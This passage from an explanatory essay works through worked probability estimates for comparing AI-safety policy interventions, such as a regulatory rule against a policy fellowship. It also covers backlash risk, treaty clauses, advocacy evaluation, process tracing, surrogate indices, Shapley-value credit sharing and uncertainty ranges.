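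The last input cannot be larger than the total risk, so someone who puts the risk from AGI at 1% cannot enter 0.02. Someone who puts it at 10% and enters 0.02 is assuming that obeying the rule would remove a fifth of the risk. The input should be lower if a rival abroad might build the same dangerous model a few months later.

### An indirect programme

A fellowship that trains people for AI policy needs a different calculation:

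12 × 0.26 × 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.000031

Here 12 is the number of people who would not otherwise have entered the field. A fellowship with 60 places would add that many at the rates used earlier, with 80% of fellows and 60% of rejected applicants working on AI policy. Each of the 12 has a 0.26 chance of being in post when AGI arrives, the earlier figure for a cohort of experts, and a 0.05 chance of holding a role that affects a decisive choice. Each such role lowers the risk by 0.0002.

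The last figure is the hardest to imagine, so it helps to split it. It could be a 1% chance that the adviser changes a decision, multiplied by a two-percentage-point fall in risk if she does (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002). Her effect is relative to whoever would otherwise have held the post. If that person would have given the same advice, the fellowship made no difference, however senior the adviser became.

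If both cost the same, the rule therefore has the larger effect, at 54 in a million compared with 31 for the fellowship. If the campaign for the rule costs $2 million and the fellowship $1 million, the fellowship has the larger effect per million dollars, at 31 in a million compared with 27.

The timing of AGI changes the order too. With a median of 20 years, the chance that the rule is in force in time falls to 0.16, and the chance that each person is in post rises to 0.36:

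| Median wait for AGI | Direct rule | Indirect programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 years | 0.000019 | 0.000043 |

The reversal is so neat because the inputs other than timing multiply to 0.00012 in both chains, so only timing separates them. With different inputs, one intervention could be better at every date. For example, if the fellowship's graduates were ten times less likely to hold a decisive role, the rule would be better at both medians.

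### Adding the chance of a backlash

Both calculations assume that the worst outcome is no effect. Now suppose the campaign has a 10% chance of causing a backlash that raises existential risk by 0.001. Opponents might organise, for example, and persuade politicians to reject every AI safety measure for several years. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, so the net effect is:

0.000054 − 0.0001 = −0.000046

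The campaign now raises the risk by 46 in a million. With a 20-year median it raises it by 81 in a million.

The backlash is only a twentieth as large as the benefit of a rule that works (0.001 against 0.02), but it outweighs the benefit because it is far more likely. It has a probability of 0.1 because only one thing has to go wrong, while the benefit has a probability of 0.0027 because the campaign has to make the difference and three more things have to go right. At a three-year median, the campaign does more good than harm only if the chance of this backlash is below 5.4%.

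The expected harm from backlash depends on what triggers it. If the campaign itself provokes it, the 10% chance of backlash applies whether or not the rule passes. If only the finished rule provokes it, the campaign is responsible only for the 0.02 it adds to the chance of adoption. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 2 in a million, and the campaign remains worthwhile. A loud public campaign is more likely to provoke backlash before the rule passes than a quiet amendment to a bill that was going to pass anyway.

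Indirect programmes need the same check. Suppose each of the 12 people has a 20% chance of joining a company and helping it build dangerous models faster. The fellowship's benefit disappears if each person who does so raises the risk by 0.000013, a fifteenth of the amount by which one person in a decisive role lowers it.

### A founding document, clause by clause

It is better to estimate the effect of each clause in a treaty separately, because a single estimate would hide the differences between them. For example, powerful governments may already have settled one clause, while anyone with a good draft could still influence another. The inputs to each estimate correspond roughly to MacAskill's tests of contingency, persistence and significance.

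Suppose someone is helping to draft a treaty for a joint AGI project. Countries have a 3% chance of signing it, whatever the drafter does. Each clause has a 50% chance of still being in force when the members take their most important vote. If a clause changes the result of that vote for the better, existential risk falls by 0.05. The clauses differ in the other two inputs:

| Clause | Drafter's addition to the chance of inclusion | Chance that it changes the vote | Fall in risk, per million |
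|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the founding members must consent to major decisions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| The leading power has no veto | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Outside organisations may advise the project | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The first row is 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000075. The veto is the most important clause, but the drafter has almost no chance of changing it. The advisory role is easy to win but rarely matters. Most of the drafter's influence is on the consent clause, which matters less than the veto but is still undecided. The numbers follow the pattern of the UN Charter, where campaigners won Article 71 but could not change the veto.

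Clauses also affect one another. If an amendment rule protected the consent clause and raised its chance of surviving from 0.5 to 0.7, the clause would be worth 10.5 in a million instead of 7.5. If a simple majority could delete it, the clause might be worth almost nothing. A drafter should estimate the amendment rule together with the clauses it protects, and subtract any risk a clause adds. For example, a consent requirement that stops a reckless release could also stop an emergency shutdown.

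### Judging whether advocacy works

How much a campaign raises the chance that a policy is adopted is one of the most important inputs and one of the hardest to measure. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that the usual tools for evaluating charities don't work for political campaigns. An evaluator can test a job-training class with a controlled experiment, but a campaign happens once, against opponents who adapt, and often shows no progress for years before it suddenly succeeds.

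Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health-care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and grassroots organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions did much the same for over a decade. They also had backing from large companies and an Oscar-winning film featuring a former vice president, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. They add that most campaigns resemble the climate campaign, so an advocate who promises to greatly increase a law's chance of passing should have to explain why their campaign would do so.

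Even a correct estimate is hard to confirm afterwards. Suppose a foundation pays for 50 independent campaigns, and each adds 0.02 to the chance that a law passes. On average they produce one extra law, but there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that they produce none. The foundation also cannot tell an extra law from one that would have passed anyway. Teles and Schmitt therefore recommend judging a whole portfolio of grants over the longest feasible period, and judging organisations by how well they adapt instead of by whether one campaign succeeded.

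This requires someone who knows the politics well. Advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance, rivals for the same grants may judge each other too harshly, and friends may be too kind. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who learns how far to trust each source. Simple measures can also mislead. An organisation that keeps losing young staff may look badly run when it is training them for more influential posts elsewhere, which for an AI fellowship would be a success.

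The article also gives some evidence for the other inputs. A law can be undone after it passes, as the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was over the following years, while airline deregulation lasted despite strong initial opposition. An early victory can also do harm by causing regulation fatigue among politicians, exhausting campaigners, or alerting opponents who had not been paying attention. These are reasons to include a backlash term, though nobody has measured how often such things happen.

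Teles and Schmitt would probably distrust a chain of multiplied probabilities, since they warn against formal methods that merely look objective. A result like 0.000054 does look much more precise than the guesses behind it. But a funder who relies on judgement alone still has to choose between a campaign and a fellowship, and writing down the inputs lets other people see where they disagree. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a compromise for the first input. It rates projects on nine conditions, such as effective champions and favourable timing, and the ratings are meant to support expert judgement. A project that scores badly on most of the conditions is unlikely to have even a 2% effect.

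### Process tracing

After a law passes, researchers can investigate whether a particular group made the difference. Political scientists do this by process tracing, in which they look inside a single case for evidence that would distinguish one explanation from another. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a think tank's report led legislators to put a certain clause in an AI bill:

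| Test | Example | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor's staff went to the report's launch | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The report came out before the clause | Still possible, but not confirmed | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The clause copies an unusual phrase from the report | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafting records name the report as the clause's only source | Confirmed, and rival explanations ruled out | Ruled out |

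The AI bills of 2026 provide examples. The theory that the Hugging Face disclosure led legislators to write the AI Kill Switch Act fails a hoop test, because the bill's text is older than the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act shares wording with California's SB 53, which is close to smoking-gun evidence that the federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk came from the California law. But the shared wording is no evidence that Congress would have lacked such a bill without California.

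Collier warns against applying the four categories too rigidly, and an addendum from 2019 points to later work that replaces them with probabilities. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% belief that the report caused the clause. She thinks there is a 40% chance of finding copied wording if it did, and a 2% chance if it didn't. If she finds copied wording, her belief rises to:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.134 ≈ 90%

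If she finds no copied wording, her estimate falls only to about 21%, because legislators often use a report without copying it. The final estimate still depends on her starting point and on two guesses about wording, but another evaluator can change those numbers and see how the result changes.

The addendum also notes that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, a frightening incident may have made legislators want a bill, while a think tank's draft determined what the bill contained. The evaluator then has to divide the effect between the incident and the draft.

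Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing* turns the method into an eight-step procedure for reviewing the charity's campaigns. The evaluator works out what the campaign was trying to change, chooses up to three outcomes, and checks what the campaign did and whether the outcomes happened. She then lists rival explanations and the evidence each would predict, before testing them all. She writes a report and scores the campaign's contribution on a scale from crucial to none that the evidence can establish. The protocol allows for inconclusive reviews.

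Oxfam GB randomly picks which projects to review from those that have finished or are far enough along. This random selection is the reviews' most useful feature for an estimate, because funders who study only famous successes, such as the Nunn–Lugar programme, will overestimate what a typical grant achieves. Oxfam has since combined 24 of these reviews, covering work done between 2003 and 2017. AI funders could do something similar by reviewing a random tenth of their grants each year.

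The method can also trace how norms form and affect decisions. Collier's examples include Nina Tannenwald's research on whether horror at the atomic bombings of 1945 created a taboo that later kept the United States from using nuclear weapons. She had to show that the horror was widespread and that policymakers came to treat not using the weapons as a rule, then compare the taboo with other explanations for their restraint. Showing that the White House accord created a norm of outside auditing would require the same steps. Records of a company delaying a model because it feared its peers' disapproval would be much better evidence than its signature on the accord.

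Process tracing works only on events that have already happened. It can test whether a fellowship's graduates influenced a law in 2026, but not whether they will influence a decision about AGI.

### Predicting long-term effects from early results

A fellowship may take 15 years to produce a senior official, and its funders can't wait that long to find out whether it works. Doctors face the same problem when they test a cancer treatment, so they often measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by combining several early results into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

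The method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has measured only the early results. The other follows different people for long enough to link the same early results to the long-term outcome. If S stands for the early results and Y for the long-term outcome, the surrogate index is the average value of Y among people with the same S:

index(s) = E[Y | S = s]

The estimated long-term effect is the average index of the people in the programme minus that of the people outside it.

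Suppose a fellowship raises the share of people working in AI policy after two years by 20 percentage points and the share with an influential publication by 10 points. In records from older nuclear policy fellowships, people working in the field after two years were 10 percentage points more likely to have a senior post 15 years later, and those with an influential publication were a further 5 points more likely. The AI fellowship's predicted effect is therefore (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.025, or two or three extra senior officials for every 100 fellows.

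This estimate is correct only under three assumptions. The fellows must be comparable with the people outside the programme, as they would be if a lottery had chosen them. The early results must capture every way the fellowship affects later careers, so an unrecorded friendship with a future minister would break this assumption. The link between early results and senior posts must be the same in AI policy as it was in nuclear policy.

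Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using the other three. Using employment and related data from only the first six quarters, they got close to the programme's true effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have worked in past studies, so that later researchers can use them with more confidence, but AI policy doesn't have one yet.

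*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method more broadly, on nine randomised trials in developing countries, and the results were less encouraging. The trials tested measures such as cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and followed people for five to 20 years. The true effects averaged about 0.105 standard deviations, but the surrogate estimates were too low by 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the version of the method, so on average they captured only about half of the real effect. The errors also varied so much between outcomes that a single estimate could be far too low or somewhat too high.

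The main reason seems to be that programmes helped people in ways the early surveys missed. The statistical predictions also tended towards the average, which shrank the predicted difference between people in and outside the programme. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound when nothing better is available. They found no clear evidence that a longer gap between the early results and the outcome made the errors worse, but nine trials may be too few to detect such an effect.

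The effect of an AI fellowship would be harder to predict. In the main version of the test, the prediction came from people in the same trial, so the two sets of data were closely matched. A funder who uses nuclear-policy careers to predict AI careers would not have such closely matched data. Doubling the result to correct for the usual underestimate would also be risky, because data on AI fellowships may not miss the same things as surveys of deworming.

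Technology companies have far more experience with this problem, since they run thousands of short experiments to predict long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that an early benefit rarely turns into a long-term harm, or the reverse. An analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of cases.

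The exceptions are more relevant to AI policy. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Early results could similarly mislead a fellowship that judged itself by how quickly its graduates found any job in AI. They could also mislead a campaign that counted laws passed, if the easiest laws to pass were weak ones that made stronger laws harder to get.

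Sigerson and colleagues also report that an early version of the outcome that matters is often hard to beat as a measure. For a fellowship, this would mean counting how many fellows hold useful policy posts after two years instead of building a complicated index. The experts thought that good surrogates usually require many past long-term experiments, which few companies have, even among the largest.

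No version of the method can estimate the last input in either chain. To measure how much senior officials reduce existential risk, researchers would need records of many worlds in which AGI arrived, some with those officials and some without. Early results can help estimate the figure of 12 people and perhaps the 0.05 chance of a decisive role, but the 0.0002 fall in existential risk remains a guess.

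### Double counting and shared credit

Several organisations usually work on the same law, and each can truthfully claim that the law would have failed without it. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the usual formula for an organisation's impact as the value of the world with the organisation minus its value without it. If two foundations each pay half the cost of the example campaign, and it could not go ahead on half the money, this formula credits each with the full 54 in a million, for a total of 108 in a million, twice what the campaign achieved.

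The formula can also underestimate impact. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Suppose the bill needed the support of any two of them to become law. Each group's impact would then be zero, because the other two would have been enough, even though the bill would have failed if none of them had supported it.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. An organisation's Shapley value is how much it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the organisations could join one at a time. *Shapley values an introductory example* uses a team card game in which the players' values add up to 300, exactly the score of the team's hand. Under the same rule, the two foundations would get 27 in a million each, and each of SB 53's sponsors would get a third of the credit.

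The direct and indirect routes share credit in the same way. Alone, the example rule is worth 54 in a million and the fellowship 31. Now suppose some of the fellows become inspectors and raise the chance that developers obey the rule from 0.5 to 0.6. The rule would then be worth about 65, so the two together are worth 65 + 31 = 96:

| | Rule | Fellowship | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 54 | 31 | 85 |
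| Value added when the other already exists | 65 | 42 | 107 |
| Shapley value | 59.5 | 36.5 | 96 |

The right row depends on the question. A funder who is sure the rule will pass should value the fellowship at 42, since that is what the fellowship would add. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit afterwards, or for comparing the records of several organisations without counting any of the benefit twice. But it needs an estimate for every combination of organisations, and ten organisations have 1,024 combinations, so in practice an evaluator would have to group them or guess.

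A single funder can also double count within its own spreadsheet. If a former fellow drafts the example rule, the funder may count her work once as part of the campaign's 0.02 and again as a decisive role credited to the fellowship. The funder can guard against this by writing down the event each estimate refers to and checking that no event appears twice.

Large reductions in risk should not be added together. Three measures that each remove 40% of the risk cannot remove 120%. If they work independently, they leave 0.6³, or about 22%, of the original risk. Adding is accurate enough for effects as small as 54 in a million.

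Some interventions make each other less effective. If a new regulator hires experts who would otherwise have advised parliament, the combined effect of the regulator and the advisory work is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Interventions are most likely to reinforce each other when a rule creates jobs for people who could not otherwise have found work in the field.

### Which inputs are guesses, and how to report a range

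Some inputs have better support than others. The ranges below are illustrative, and each runs from the central value divided by some factor to the central value multiplied by the same factor. They assume a median of three years until AGI.

| Input | Central value | Range | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rule:* added chance of adoption | 0.02 | 0.004–0.1 | Past campaigns and expert judgement |
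| In force in time | 0.45 | 0.28–0.72 | Records of how long policies last |
| Covers the developer | 0.6 | 0.38–0.96 | The bill's text and forecasts about the industry |
| Developer obeys | 0.5 | 0.31–0.8 | Treaties and the EU's AI Act |
| Fall in risk | 0.02 | 0.004–0.1 | None that is direct |
| *Fellowship:* extra people | 12 | 6–24 | Careers of accepted and rejected applicants |
| In post in time | 0.26 | 0.16–0.42 | Career records |
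| Decisive role | 0.05 | 0.01–0.25 | A few historical cases |
| Fall in risk per role | 0.0002 | 0.00002–0.002 | None that is direct |

Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest would give the rule a range from about 0.5 to 5,500 in a million. That is too wide, because five independent inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. A better approximation takes the natural logarithm of how far each input can vary, squares these numbers, adds them and takes the square root. The rule has two inputs that could be wrong by a factor of 5 and three that could be wrong by a factor of 1.6:

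√(2 × (ln 5)² + 3 × (ln 1.6)²) ≈ 2.42

Since e^2.42 is about 11, the result could be 11 times higher or lower than 54, a range of roughly 5 to 600 in a million. The same method gives the fellowship a range of roughly 2 to 600 in a million. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the central estimates of 54 and 31 are a poor reason to prefer the rule to the fellowship.

It also matters whether the central values are medians or averages. If they are averages and the inputs are independent, their product is the expected fall in risk. If they are medians, the expected fall is larger, because a few very high possibilities pull up the average. Treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the expected effect would be about 160 in a million for the rule and 150 for the fellowship. The rule's lead nearly vanishes, although none of the central values has changed. (The calculation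 is approximate, since a probability cannot go above 1.)

A range for the benefit can hide the chance of harm, so the campaign's supporters should report the 10% chance of a backlash, and the result if it happens, next to the other figures. They should also give separate results for early and late AGI, because the better choice depends on when AGI arrives, and an average would hide this.

More research narrows some ranges much more than others. Even if the fellowship tracked its applicants well enough to know exactly how many extra people it had brought into the field, its estimate could still be off by a factor of 17, down from 19. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from how often those people reach decisive roles and how much difference they make when they do.
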